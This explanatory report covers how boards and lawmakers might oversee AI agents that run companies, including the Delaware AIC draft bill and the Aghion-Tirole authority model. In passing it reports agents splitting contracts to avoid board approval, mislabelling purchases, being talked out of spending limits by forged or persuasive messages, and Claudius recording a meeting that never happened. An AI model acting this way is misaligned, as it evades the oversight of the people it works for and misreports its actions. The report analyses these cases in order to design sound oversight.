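Directors can't study every update, so they could reserve the decision to switch AI models for themselves and leave minor updates to a named employee. The employee would first run the new version on past decisions. If it would have rejected 80 of last quarter's 300 contracts, the employee should tell the board before the new version starts signing contracts.

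Something outside the agent must also enforce the limits on its permissions. If a spending limit exists only in an agent's instructions, a convincing message may persuade the agent to drop it, much as a forged board vote swayed Claudius's AI boss. The company's bank or payment system should refuse payments above the limit, and only someone acting for the board should be able to change the limit.

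### Twenty contracts of $60,000

Suppose the manufacturer's board reserves every contract worth more than $1 million. The purchasing agent is buying $1.2 million of steel from one supplier, and the next board meeting is six weeks away. The agent signs twenty contracts of $60,000 each, all below the limit, so the directors never see the deal.

An agent may split a large contract into smaller ones without intending to avoid the board. If its training or instructions reward quick, cheap purchases, and large contracts always wait weeks for approval, it may learn that small contracts work better. Human managers split contracts too, but an agent can draft twenty contracts as easily as one.

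An aggregation rule ensures that the board reviews large spending even when it is split into small contracts. The company adds up what it has committed to pay each supplier over the past twelve months, and the board must approve any contract that would take a supplier's total above $1 million. The first sixteen contracts total $960,000 and go through without board approval. The seventeenth would bring the total to $1.02 million, so it goes to the board with a list of the previous sixteen.

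The details of the rule matter:

- The twelve months should be a rolling period. If the count restarted every January, the agent could sign ten contracts in December and ten more in January, and neither year's total would exceed $600,000.
- The rule should also add up purchases for the same purpose. Otherwise the agent could buy the steel from four suppliers at $300,000 each.
- All agents should share one count. Twenty copies of the purchasing agent could otherwise sign one contract each, and each would be well within its own limit.
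- The count should use the most that the company could have to pay. A $60,000 contract that renews automatically for ten years is really a $600,000 commitment.

If the agent labels its own purchases, it can still get around the rule by calling half the steel "maintenance supplies". The count should therefore rely as far as possible on records the agent does not write, such as bank payments, delivery notes and public registers of who owns each supplier.

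Some important contracts cost too little to reach a spending threshold. For $50,000, the manufacturer could promise to buy a component from a single supplier for five years, or give a software firm access to all its customer data. A board should reserve such contracts by type, whatever they cost.

### The cost of reserving too much

Lowering the limit from $1 million to $50,000 in response to the twenty contracts would give the directors much more to read, most of it about routine orders. Suppose that 3 of the quarter's 300 contracts are worth more than $1 million and 120 are worth more than $50,000. At half an hour per contract, each director's reading would rise from 1.5 hours a quarter to 60.

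The aggregation rule can also send the board too many approval requests. A steel supplier that sells the company $4 million a year will pass $1 million in about three months, and every order after that would need approval. The board could avoid this by approving a yearly ceiling of, say, $5 million for that supplier. The agent would then need further approval only to exceed the ceiling.

Approvals also take time. If a supplier offers cheap steel for 48 hours in April and the board doesn't meet until June, the company loses the offer. Delaware law lets a board committee consist of a single director, who could approve urgent purchases between meetings. The whole board can also act without meeting if every director consents in writing or electronically.

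Directors can sign a consent that takes effect only if a certain event happens within 60 days, and can withdraw it until that event happens. In April they could approve a large steel purchase on the condition that the price falls below $900 a tonne by the end of May. The agent could then act within minutes on a decision that humans had made. But directors who consent separately by email don't hear one another's doubts, so these methods suit urgent purchases better than mergers.

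In Germany, reserving too many decisions could also be unlawful. If the supervisory board had to consent to ordinary purchases, it would come close to managing the company itself, which section 111(4) prohibits.

A board could set its limit according to how much time its directors have. If each director can spend 20 hours a quarter on approvals, and examining a large contract properly takes four hours, they can examine about five contracts. Under the $1 million limit, they would receive three and have time left for a contract caught by the aggregation rule. They would receive 120 under the $50,000 limit, which would leave ten minutes for each.

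## What role do legal scholars leave to human directors in a self-driving corporation?

A list of reserved matters sets out what directors decide, but not why a human should decide it. Legal scholars have debated that question for about a decade, often assuming weaker AI than companies can now buy. In *Self-Driving Corporations?*, Armour and Eidenmüller (2020) gave that name to companies in which AI replaces the humans at the top, and worked out what purpose company law would then serve.

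### From fewer managers to no directors

Armour and Eidenmüller start from the usual view that company law exists mainly to make it cheaper to run a business with other people's money. Much of it deals with managers who might serve themselves rather than the shareholders, and it leaves harm to outsiders mostly to other laws.

AI that assists people reduces some of these costs. If software replaces forty of the manufacturer's fifty buyers, forty fewer people can favour a friend's firm or neglect their work. But the few who choose, test and instruct the software affect every purchase. Armour and Eidenmüller therefore suspect that the costs may change in kind without falling in total. They call the oversight of these choices *data governance* and expect it to make directors' work harder.

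Directors would, for example, need to know what kind of mistakes the software makes. Suppose ten of the 300 supplier contracts are bad for the company, and software picks out contracts for the directors to read. If it picks five, all of them bad, it has perfect *precision* (no false alarms) but a *recall* of only 50%, because it missed half of the bad ones. Another system might pick fifty and catch all ten, but raise forty false alarms. A director who hears only that the software is "accurate" can't tell which kind the company has bought. In 2013, only 3% of American boards had a technology committee to handle such questions.

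The next step is AI that replaces the directors. Armour and Eidenmüller expected this to happen first in subsidiaries with one narrow job, such as a company that owns a single self-driving taxi. A firm with 500 taxis might own 500 such companies, each taking its own bookings and sending its own bills. If a taxi causes a crash, the victims can normally claim only against the company that owns it. If that company has $40,000 and no insurance, and the injuries cost $2 million, the victims bear most of the loss.

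The parent's shareholders could still sue the parent's directors for setting up the subsidiaries badly. But a subsidiary without directors has no one who might have overseen it more carefully for fear of being sued.

This changes the purpose of requiring human directors. Shareholders in an ordinary company benefit from directors who keep managers honest. The owner of a self-driving taxi company may gain nothing from a human director, so a law that required one would be a form of regulation, adding to the company's costs so that a person oversees what it does. Armour and Eidenmüller think the traditional case for such a law, based on transparency and accountability, is weak. They expect competition to push companies to drop human decision-makers wherever algorithms do better.

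### Substitutes for human directors

Without directors, the company's goals matter more. German law requires a management board to act in the company's best interests and leaves much to its judgement. Armour and Eidenmüller think lawmakers could, and perhaps should, give an algorithm a more exact goal, including how much weight to give the share price and over what period. The algorithm would pursue that goal rigidly, and they ask whether anyone would want a self-driving corporation to run a nuclear power plant mainly to raise its share price in the short term.

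Even a good goal would not prevent *algorithmic failure*, their term for unlawful acts triggered by an algorithm that cause physical or financial harm. They consider three substitutes for the directors who might have prevented the harm or paid for it:

- **Prior assessment of the algorithm.** The founders would have to declare that its goals fall within a range permitted by law. If the company later strayed outside that range, the authorities would close it down.
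- **Strict liability with compulsory insurance.** The company would pay for algorithmic failure even if nobody had been careless, and would need enough insurance to do so. Insurers would charge safer companies less.
- **Unlimited pro rata shareholder liability.** Each shareholder would owe a share of any unpaid damages. If the taxi company's victims were still owed $1.96 million, a shareholder with 10% of the shares would owe $196,000. This is an alternative to insurance, and a less practical one, because owners can hide behind chains of foreign companies.

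All of these need a government willing to impose them. Armour and Eidenmüller expect countries to compete for AI investment by offering lax rules, at least at first. Some countries apply the law of the place where a company's daily management happens, but a self-driving corporation could locate its daily management wherever it is registered. Armour and Eidenmüller consider it naive to rely on voluntary cooperation between states, and think coordinated rules are realistic only within bodies such as the EU.

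An insurer could supervise a company more strictly than many boards do, because it would have its own money at stake and could compare hundreds of companies. But it would have reason to watch only for harm it has to pay for. If the manufacturer's agent overpays for steel by 20% in every contract, it breaks no law and injures no outsider, so this is not algorithmic failure. None of the three substitutes would do much to stop it. Unlimited liability would give shareholders a stronger reason to watch the company, but it would not help them see its contracts.

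### What has changed since 2020

Armour and Eidenmüller wrote that the AI of the time would not replace senior executives and that no software could manage a whole company. About 95% of machine-learning applications then learned from examples labelled by people. Training them required many similar past cases, so AI seemed unable to make strategic decisions, which are rare and specific to each company. Luna, an AI, opened and managed Andon Market without such cases, though the shop has lost money.

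Automation also seems to be happening in a different order than Armour and Eidenmüller expected. They thought the first self-driving companies would be subsidiaries with narrow purposes, because a company could automate one task long before AI matched humans in general. In the recent trials, general-purpose models have run small but varied businesses.

Their claim that algorithms "simply optimize a given goal function" has held up less well. Claudius sold goods at a loss, and Luna lost track of its own attendance policy. Neither was enriching itself, but owners who don't get what they asked for have much the same problem whatever the cause. Armour and Eidenmüller were therefore too quick to expect the problems between owners and managers to fade. The old reason for having a board, to check management on the owners' behalf, still applies when the managers are AI agents.

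Their argument about outsiders is stronger, because the victims of a taxi crash need compensation whether or not the agent followed its goal.

### Directors who decide

Scholars disagree about human directors partly because they have different jobs in mind for them. A director might be there to make decisions, set goals, answer for harm, or be a person against whom the law can be enforced.

Petrin expects software to take over decision-making from humans. Boards do mostly what he calls judgement work, which needs creativity, strategy and social skill, and he doubts that humans will always be better than software at any of it. Having several directors is useful because a group often decides better than one person. Once software can provide that benefit faster and better, Petrin expects it to replace the directors with a "fused board". The board would then merge with management, because its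 main function is to monitor managers who might serve themselves, and properly programmed software would need little monitoring. Software would also have the capacity to do both jobs.

Replacing directors with AI seems less radical to Watson (2021). In *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*, she argues that the business corporation has been separate from human beings since the 17th century, when the boards of companies such as the English East India Company came to serve the shareholders' capital rather than the shareholders themselves. If directors are already constrained to serve capital, AI replacements might change less than people expect.

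Petrin's argument depends heavily on the software being "properly programmed". Somebody has to check that it is, and a fused management can't credibly certify itself. Seymour Cash was a poor check on Claudius because the two ran on the same model. Merging them into one system would have removed even Cash's occasional refusals.

Möslein, writing in 2017, wanted human directors to keep more of the job. He argued that they may delegate decisions to machines but must keep the ultimate management function. They must choose the system and its tasks carefully and understand the guidelines that drive it, though not every detail of the code. It also seems to him that they must double-check its decisions. Directors could not carry out that last duty for 300 contracts a quarter, let alone 30,000.

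Möslein also predicted that directors might one day breach their duty of care by failing to use AI. They would then have the odd task of checking the decisions of a system they had to use because it decides better than they do.

Rhee (2024) argues in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* that a director who relies on an AI nobody can explain may only be rubber-stamping its decisions. He adds that if people could explain the AI's output, they could reproduce it with ordinary tools and would have much less need for an AI manager. This second claim goes too far, because an answer is often easier to check than to find. An AI might compare 10,000 suppliers to find one that is 8% cheaper, and a director could confirm the price with a phone call. A director has no such quick way to confirm a forecast that a factory will be unprofitable in ten years.

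Company law assumes that directors use their own judgement. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, asks what "owning a decision" would mean if a black-box AI had designed the strategy, compared the options and recommended one. Courts already have rules for boards that consult experts, but her summary, *AI Judgment Rules* (2024), argues that these rules don't account for what is different about AI. A director can ask an accountant to justify a valuation. An AI can also give reasons, but they may not be the ones that produced its answer.

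Courts usually defer to directors' judgement on business decisions. Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that this deference is harder to sustain when directors can't understand or meaningfully question the systems they use. Siebecker (2025) wants significant decisions to stay based on human judgement. Directors can exercise that judgement if they can test a proposal for themselves, even if they can't follow how the AI agent arrived at it. If they can't do either, they have no judgement of their own to base their vote on.

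### Directors who set goals

Setting goals looks like a job that human directors could keep, because they can tell an AI agent to cut costs by 5% without knowing why it chose a supplier. Armour and Eidenmüller expect company lawyers to argue about this job more than any other.

Nobody can write a complete set of goals in advance. Enriques and Zetzsche, in *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy*, point out that contracts and laws always leave gaps, which boards fill as new situations arise. For example, an AI agent told to cut costs without making deliveries less reliable can't tell from that instruction whether to drop a loyal supplier delayed for a month by a flood. Directors can keep filling such gaps without monitoring every decision, as long as the agent refers them to the board instead of filling them itself.

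Enriques and Zetzsche argue that predictions that technology will make boards unnecessary commit the "tech nirvana fallacy" of comparing perfect machines with fallible humans. Some of their evidence is out of date. They described software that projects past data forward and follows fixed yes-or-no rules, and they said machines could not be trained in ethics. Current models can discuss a vague rule at length, but applying it reliably is harder. Claudius, for example, offered a security guard less than the minimum wage.

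Legal scholars mainly ask whether the person who selects the AI system has a conflict of interest, which matters however good the system is. For example, a shareholder with 30% of a manufacturer might also own a steelworks with spare capacity, and persuade the manufacturer's board to adopt an agent that favours suppliers with spare capacity. The agent could follow its instructions perfectly and still enrich that shareholder at the expense of the others. An investigator would find no bribe, and a more capable agent would make the scheme more effective.

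Enriques and Zetzsche expect boards to survive partly because shareholders can't simply monitor management themselves. Directors with no stake in the choice of AI agent could ask who proposed the agent, who wrote its goals and who profits from them, without having to follow its reasoning about, for example, steel prices. According to a summary of their article, *Corporate Technologies and the Fallacy of Tech Nirvana* (2020), the core problems might be solved once humans give up control to machines altogether, but humans would then "have more pressing issues to worry about".

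### Directors who answer for harm

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, thinks companies should not use AI unless humans are responsible for it. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025) compares AI with tobacco, asbestos and opioids, and argues that shareholders often keep their profits when a company never fully pays for the damage its products cause. He would begin with strict liability, and he considers a company's ignorance of how its AI works "the exact opposite of a defense". Later, a company might be able to defend itself by proving that its AI was safer and more reliable than human decision-making alone.

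Strine expects people to know how the AI typically behaves where the company uses it, but not to understand every detail. For instance, a bank's directors should see its loan system as both a loan officer and a customer would.

Strine's cautionary example is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron claimed to have protected itself against a fall in its own share price through separate entities, but it had funded these almost entirely with Enron shares. If the price fell, the protection would lose its value just when the company needed it. Strine thinks the directors would have seen this if they had asked management to explain how the protection would work.

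Directors could also learn a good deal about an AI manager by asking simple questions. But Enron's hedge was a single arrangement that somebody could explain in an afternoon, while an AI purchasing agent may make thousands of decisions and change its methods between board meetings. An explanation given at one meeting could be wrong by the next.

Even if directors can't follow an agent's decisions, the threat of liability can affect whether they deploy it, how much they let it do and whether they keep it. A cautious board might refuse to use the agent at all, and Strine might well approve. Once the agent is at work, a director who is liable for decisions they can't follow is in effect an insurer, but has much less money than an insurance company. Enriques and Zetzsche describe a related prediction that people will be less willing to serve on boards if their reputations depend on algorithms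 they can't review.

Rhee would let some AI managers be held liable for their own wrongs. An AI could pay compensation if the law recognised it as a person and required it to have funds. He would limit this to private firms that are not corporations, such as partnerships, because corporations can do more damage and should keep human directors. He would also require federal registration and a quick way to remove the AI.

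Legal form is only a rough guide to how much damage a firm can do, though. Bloomberg L.P., the financial data company, is a partnership with about 20,000 employees. Also, making the AI pay might compensate victims without making the AI more careful. As Möslein points out, a machine may not try to avoid personal liability as a human would, unless it is programmed to.

Petrin thinks companies and shareholders would be more likely to sue the AI's supplier. Armour and Eidenmüller reply that the company using an AI can prevent harm most cheaply, because it decides how to design and deploy the algorithm. Their argument was more convincing when they expected large companies to train models on their own data. A manufacturer that rents a finished agent controls the agent's tasks and permissions but not its training, so both the manufacturer and the supplier should have a reason to be careful.

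### Directors whom the law can reach

The least demanding job for a human director is to be someone a court can summon, question and give orders to. Strine wants such a person somewhere above every company that uses AI. If a company without human managers causes harm, he would pass liability up the chain of owners until it reaches a well-funded entity with human investors and a human governing body. Victims of any of the 500 taxi companies could then claim against the parent. This would address much of the problem that Armour and Eidenmüller saw in self-driving subsidiaries, without requiring 500 human directors. But, as with their own proposals, small tax havens could earn fees by offering protection from it.

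Sergio Gramitto Ricci's *Artificial Agents in Corporate Boardrooms* (2020) discusses AI systems that do a director's work. According to Enriques and Zetzsche, he opposes giving algorithms legal personality and suggests Roman slave law as a possible model. Enslaved people in Rome could run businesses even though the law treated them as property, and their owners were liable for at least some of the debts. Under this model, an AI could have a director's skills without a director's legal status, and the human or company that owned it would still answer for what it did, though that owner might not understand the business.

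In 2014, the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that software called Vital had joined its board. Möslein notes that Vital was never legally a director and that the human directors treated it as a board member with observer status.

Möslein expects the law to rely less on punishing directors afterwards and more on checking algorithms in advance. Shareholders, supervisory boards and company-law courts lack the technical knowledge to do these checks. State agencies might do them instead, but he fears this would threaten the freedom to run a business. He also assumed that analysing a robot director's code would show fairly easily whether it would obey the rules. Nobody can reliably predict a large AI model's behaviour that way today, so advance checks will miss some problems and the law will still need someone to hold to account afterwards.

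Of the four jobs, this one depends least on directors understanding the agents' decisions. A court can order them to close a factory or hand over records even if they don't know why the agents ran the factory as they did. They need enough power over the agents to carry out the order, but they don't need to have used that power before. Directors who approve everything management proposes could therefore do this job well, so a law that requires human directors does not by itself prevent nominal control.

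## Could a company run by AI do without a board?

If human directors can approve every decision without having any control, a lawmaker might drop them and supervise AI-run companies in some other way. Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be human, but a draft bill there would create a new kind of company without directors, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AI agent would manage it for a single owner. Some legal scholars think American law already lets software run a company that has neither a board nor an owner.

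### Companies without owners

The scholars' argument rests on the limited liability company (LLC), a common American business form. An LLC needs no board, and its owners, called members, can arrange its affairs largely as they like in a contract called the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes how a founder could leave software in charge of one:

1. The founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
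2. The LLC adopts an operating agreement under which it does whatever the software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software, and any machines it needs, to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The LLC is a legal person, although the software is not. Bayern's earlier article, *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017), argues that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to whatever an algorithm produces. An ordinary contract can similarly depend on next month's steel price.

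Step four is the weakest. Matt Scherer, Bayern's main critic, thinks courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left. Bayern's alternative is for the founder to set up two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both, so that each has an owner on paper but no human members. Delaware's corporation law stops shares held circularly like this from voting, but LLC laws typically have no such rule. Bayern adds that the method needs to work in only one state, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of its home state.

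In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) considers such companies dangerous and very hard to regulate. Governments, particularly in the US, can't tell who controls the companies they register, so they don't know which are controlled by software. Companies could leave a state that tightened its rules, and states that compete for registrations have little reason to be strict. LoPucki wrote that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting Bayern's premises.

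A 2023 essay in *Science*, "Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law", was more favorable. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, cite its claim that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. John Nay, who co-wrote the 2023 essay, runs Norm Ai, a company that is helping Delaware develop the AIC.

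Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, the official responsible for registering companies. In July 2025 she thought an AI probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, GovTech reported. Bayern's method avoids this problem because a human starts the company and then leaves.

### An agent, an owner and no board

The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), keeps an owner but gives management to software. The 2 June version defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions towards set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". Under section 81-301, the agent manages the AIC and conducts its business. The owner can set limits in the operating agreement that the agent must obey. But the agreement can't change section 81-301, so it presumably couldn't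 put a human board in charge.

An individual could in principle own an AIC, but during the trial only a Delaware entity may apply, and the draft's definition of an entity excludes individuals. Every AIC in the trial would therefore belong to another organisation.

Suppose the manufacturer moves its purchasing into an AIC. The AIC, like Armour and Eidenmüller's self-driving subsidiaries, has no directors. The manufacturer's directors would still supervise it from one level up, and their June summary might look the same as before. If an LLC owned the AIC instead, there might be no board at either level. The draft prohibits one AIC from owning another, but it does not clearly stop an LLC that follows a program's decisions from owning an AIC, as long as the application names a human contact.

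On a literal reading, an AIC in the trial could test its business only with other entities. The manufacturer's AIC could buy steel from a supplier, but Andon Market could not become an AIC and keep selling candles to passers-by.

The agent must keep a signed record of every action. If the AIC loses its agent, the owner must name another AI agent within 30 days and manage the company in the meantime, which could be hard for an owner with no staff who know the business.

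The draft divides a board's usual work between the owner, the agent and the state:

| Function of an ordinary board | Who holds it in an AIC |
|---|---|
| Setting the company's purpose | The owner, in a statement filed with the state |
| Setting strategy | The agent, within that purpose and the operating agreement |
| Choosing and replacing management | The owner, who designates the agent and can change its training |
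| Approving large deals | The agent, though the operating agreement could probably reserve some for the owner |
| Deciding on dividends | Either the agent or the owner, if enough capital remains |
| Keeping the company solvent | The owner, who must add capital when it runs short |
| Monitoring management | The owner and the state, who may both inspect the records |
| Ensuring that the accounts are reliable | Nobody in particular, as the agent writes the records and the draft requires no regular independent audit |
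| Deciding to sue | Apparently only the owner |
| Closing the company | The owner, the state or a court |

Some of these answers are uncertain. The draft does not expressly allow the owner to dismiss the agent, although the power to designate an agent should include the power to dismiss it. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file lawsuits, but section 81-702 allows only the owner to sue in the AIC's name.

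### The state as supervisor

The trial would take place in a regulatory sandbox, a programme that relaxes some rules so businesses can test something new under official supervision. A committee with ten voting members would decide whom to admit. They would include the Secretary of State as chair, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the state's AI Commission, together with lawyers and people with experience of AI. The committee could attach conditions, and could exempt an applicant from particular state rules if the agencies that enforce them agreed.

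The Secretary of State or her designee would run the programme day to day. She could demand to see any AIC's records. She could also suspend a test at once, and order the AIC dissolved, if she had reasonable grounds to believe the owner was breaking the law, going beyond the approved business or harming the state's interests. The owner could appeal only to the committee she chairs.

Before joining the test, each applicant would have to swear that it has the "technical and operational ability" to terminate its agent, both when the test ends and if the state ends it early. It would also have to describe its emergency measures for stopping unauthorised activity. The draft doesn't expressly require anyone to try the shutdown before the agent starts work.

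These are strong powers for stopping a harmful company, but the committee would be a poor substitute for a board. Its members would approve a business plan once and then look for violations and harm to the public. If the agent merely overpaid for steel, only the owner would have much reason to object, not the committee or an insurer.

The arrangement is temporary. Each test could last up to 24 months and the programme up to 30, and the Act would expire 36 months after its enactment. Patibanda-Sanchez wants to move the AIC into ordinary law if the trial goes well, and she and Nay expect the trial to give legislators "a full record" on which to decide. But the committee would have up to six months after the last test to publish its final report. If the programme began six months after enactment and a test ran until the programme ended, the Act would expire before the report was due.

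### Does anyone have to read the records?

The draft does not expressly require anyone to read the agent's records. The agent must write them, and the owner must keep them for at least two years after leaving the programme. The owner "may access" them and the Secretary of State "may seek" them.

Other provisions make it harder to ignore the records completely. An applicant needs a plan for monitoring the test, and must agree to send the state periodic reports and notify it promptly of any "adverse event". The owner would therefore need some way of noticing such events.

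No one could read everything anyway, because under the draft a record includes everything the agent receives as input or creates as output. For 300 supplier contracts, that would mean every email, price list and discarded draft, as well as the contracts themselves. A signature also proves only that the agent produced a record, so Claudius could have signed its note about the security meeting that never took place.

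The owner owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care. Corporate directors have a duty of oversight, which requires them to set up a system that alerts them to serious risks and to act on those alerts. A Delaware judge could decide that an AIC's owner has a similar duty, but it is hard to see who would enforce it. Shareholders in a corporation can sue careless directors on the company's behalf. In an AIC, only the owner can sue in the company's name, so it would have to sue itself. A court-appointed receiver might be able to sue the owner after the company failed, though the draft does not mention this.

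The owner could probably weaken the duty as well. The draft's list of what the operating agreement can't excuse includes bad faith, intentional misconduct and wilful lawbreaking, but not ordinary carelessness.

### Can a passive owner keep the liability shield?

In many cases it could. Under Section 81-303, the AIC's debts are its own. Victims can't recover from the owner merely because it owns the AIC. If the AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time, they also can't argue that it was just the owner's instrument or representative.

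The draft lets the Secretary of State set the minimum capital. Suppose the minimum is $500,000 and the manufacturer's AIC has $2 million of liabilities, including possible claims against it. The AIC then needs more than $2.5 million in assets and at least $500,000 in cash. It must also be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its kind of business. An agent that paid several suppliers in advance could reduce the cash below the minimum in an afternoon. Part of the liability shield would then be missing until the owner topped up the cash.

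This gives the owner a good reason to watch the AIC's finances, but not to read its contracts. An automatic alert on the bank balance would reveal the missing cash without showing the owner whether the agent was managing well.

Even if the AIC has enough capital, the owner is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if it allowed business that it knew or should have known was outside the stated purpose. For example, if the AIC's purpose is to buy steel and components and the agent starts speculating in copper, an owner that never checked the records might still be liable, because it could have opened them at any time.

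Victims would find it harder to hold the owner liable if the agent stayed within its purpose but broke the law, for example by agreeing with rival buyers' agents to keep steel prices low. They would have to show that the owner "used" the AIC to do this. Under the draft, an AI agent is presumed to intend the foreseeable consequences of its acts, which would help the victims sue the AIC, but there is no similar presumption about the owner. The draft's definition of a wilful violation does include cases where the violator should have known better, so ignorance would not be a complete defence.

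The owner probably wouldn't lose the shield because of poor record-keeping, since under section 81-303 a failure to observe management formalities is not by itself a reason to make the owner liable. The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, nevertheless lists the log of the agent's activity among the conditions for keeping the shield, and also asks whether the log could become the evidence that defeats it. If it could, a cautious owner would have to choose between reading the log closely enough to stop trouble and reading so little of it that they could deny knowing about the trouble.

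Critics disagree about whether the shield is too weak or too strong. According to Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, the law professor Ann Lipton doubts that it would protect owners as intended. Section 81-302 may weaken the shield because owners can still be liable under other laws for their own conduct. A victim could argue that the manufacturer was careless in choosing or instructing the agent, without blaming the manufacturer for anything the agent did.

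Jenkins asks why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, also considers the shield too generous and poorly justified.

Zeberkiewicz compares the shield to that of any LLC, whose owners aren't automatically liable for its debts. The comparison is fair for owners, but an ordinary LLC usually has human managers whom victims can sue for their own wrongdoing, and an AIC has none. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* suggests that an AIC could be an entirely new challenge for the insurers who cover directors and officers.

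### Would a legal identity make agents accountable?

Supporters point out that companies already use autonomous agents. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the draft, said that the investment bank Morgan Stanley was giving agents access to its stock-trading platforms. In his view, nobody is clearly accountable when an agent's transaction goes wrong. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban would fail and that, if such businesses could not operate legally in the US, they would move offshore or onto anonymous networks. An AIC would give injured parties a company with capital that they could sue, and a record of what its agent did.

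Arbel and colleagues propose a kind of AI-run company that they expect to respond rationally to liability. The threat of liability might work better on the owners, who can lose the capital they put in.

The supporters' argument is strongest for agents that nobody admits to owning, but the owners of those agents are the least likely to apply to join the trial. A manufacturer that uses an agent under its own name is already easy to sue. Joining is voluntary, and the draft doesn't close Bayern's route, so anyone who wants to hide an agent behind an ordinary LLC could still try. LoPucki's complaint that states can't tell which companies are controlled by software would still hold for every company without "AIC" in its name.

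LoPucki's point about competition between states applies to Delaware, where taxes and fees from registered companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit" to that revenue. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" in April 2026 when the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a digital currency.

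Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, raises a concern about a conflict of interest, because the official who would run the programme presented it jointly with the founder of Norm Ai, the firm developing it. Norm Ai may well know more about AI-run companies than the state does, but that is also a reason for someone independent to check its work.

Outsiders would find that difficult. Quinn points out that the draft would exempt many records from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. An AIC would have to tell its trading partners who owns it, that the state does not endorse it, when the test ends and where to complain. The public could look up its owner and purpose, but not the reports, complaints or agent's logs that the state collected. The committee could publish interim results, but only the final report is compulsory.

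The plan's critics might welcome a federal inquiry, partly because of the secrecy. On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer asking for documents about the AIC. According to TechSpot, Comer wants details of safety assessments and industry's involvement, and is concerned that putting an AI in charge could protect owners and investors from liability for harm. He warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

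As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the draft bill in the state legislature. Spotlight Delaware reported in June that it would likely be introduced in 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax and fees, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

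## Why might real control pass to management while the board keeps its formal powers?

A board can keep its formal powers without effort, but using them takes time. Suppose, for illustration, that ten directors each give a company 250 hours a year and that its AI agents make 10,000 decisions a day. If the directors divide the work and spend five minutes on each decision, they can review 30,000 decisions a year, which is as many as the agents make in three days.

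The figure of 250 hours a year is realistic. Spencer Stuart (2024) found that directors of public companies averaged 242 hours of board work a year. According to NACD, an association of American directors, independent directors put in less than 250 hours a year a decade ago and now put in more than 300. But directors don't divide all of this work among themselves. They spend nearly 90 hours a year in board meetings (Fortune, 2025), where they all consider the same thing. At five minutes per decision, 90 hours of meetings would cover 1,080 decisions, and the agents make that many in less than three hours.

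Directors of a large company with human managers can't review every decision either, so being unable to do so under AI management doesn't prove that a board would lose control. Directors can learn a lot by investigating a few well-chosen cases. Whether they keep control depends largely on how closely they will look when management knows more than they do and is usually right.

### A model of formal and real authority

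Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model a principal who has the right to decide and a subordinate who makes proposals. A board and its management are one of their examples. The company can carry out one of several projects, or none. At first the projects all look alike, and at least one is so bad that nobody would choose blindly. Both sides then investigate:

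- The board finds out what every project is worth with probability E. This costs it g(E) in time and effort, and each further increase in E costs more than the last.
- The manager finds out with probability e.
- The board's favourite project is worth B to the board. The manager also has a favourite, and α (alpha) is the chance that it is the same project. In the simplest version, the manager's favourite is worth nothing to the board if the two differ.

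An informed board picks its own favourite, whatever the manager proposes. If only the manager is informed, the board approves the manager's proposal, because it is worth αB on average and the board has nothing better to suggest. If neither is informed, the company does nothing. The board's expected gain is therefore:

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

An uninformed board can already expect eαB, so becoming informed adds only (1 − αe)B. The board investigates until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in:

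(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

g′(E) is the marginal cost of raising the board's chance of being informed. The left side shrinks as the manager becomes better informed or its aims move closer to the board's, so the board investigates less.

The manager has real authority when the board is uninformed and approves what the manager proposes, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. The board could still refuse, but on average refusing would leave the company worse off. Control can pass to management in this way without anyone deceiving or intimidating the directors.

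### A human manager and an AI agent

For example, let B = 1 and g(E) = E²/2. Then g′(E) = E, and the board chooses E = 1 − αe. The values of e and α below are invented.

Suppose a human manager is informed 60% of the time and shares the board's favourite 80% of the time. The board becomes informed with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52, and the manager has real authority with probability 0.48 × 0.6, or about 0.29. If the manager is instead an AI agent that is informed 99% of the time and shares the board's favourite 95% of the time, the board's probability of being informed falls to about 0.06, and the agent's probability of having real authority rises to about 0.93.

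| Manager | e | α | Board informed (E) | Manager's real authority | Board's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Agent with the human's aims | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Agent as the board sees it | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| The same agent if α is really 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| The same agent if the board knows this | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

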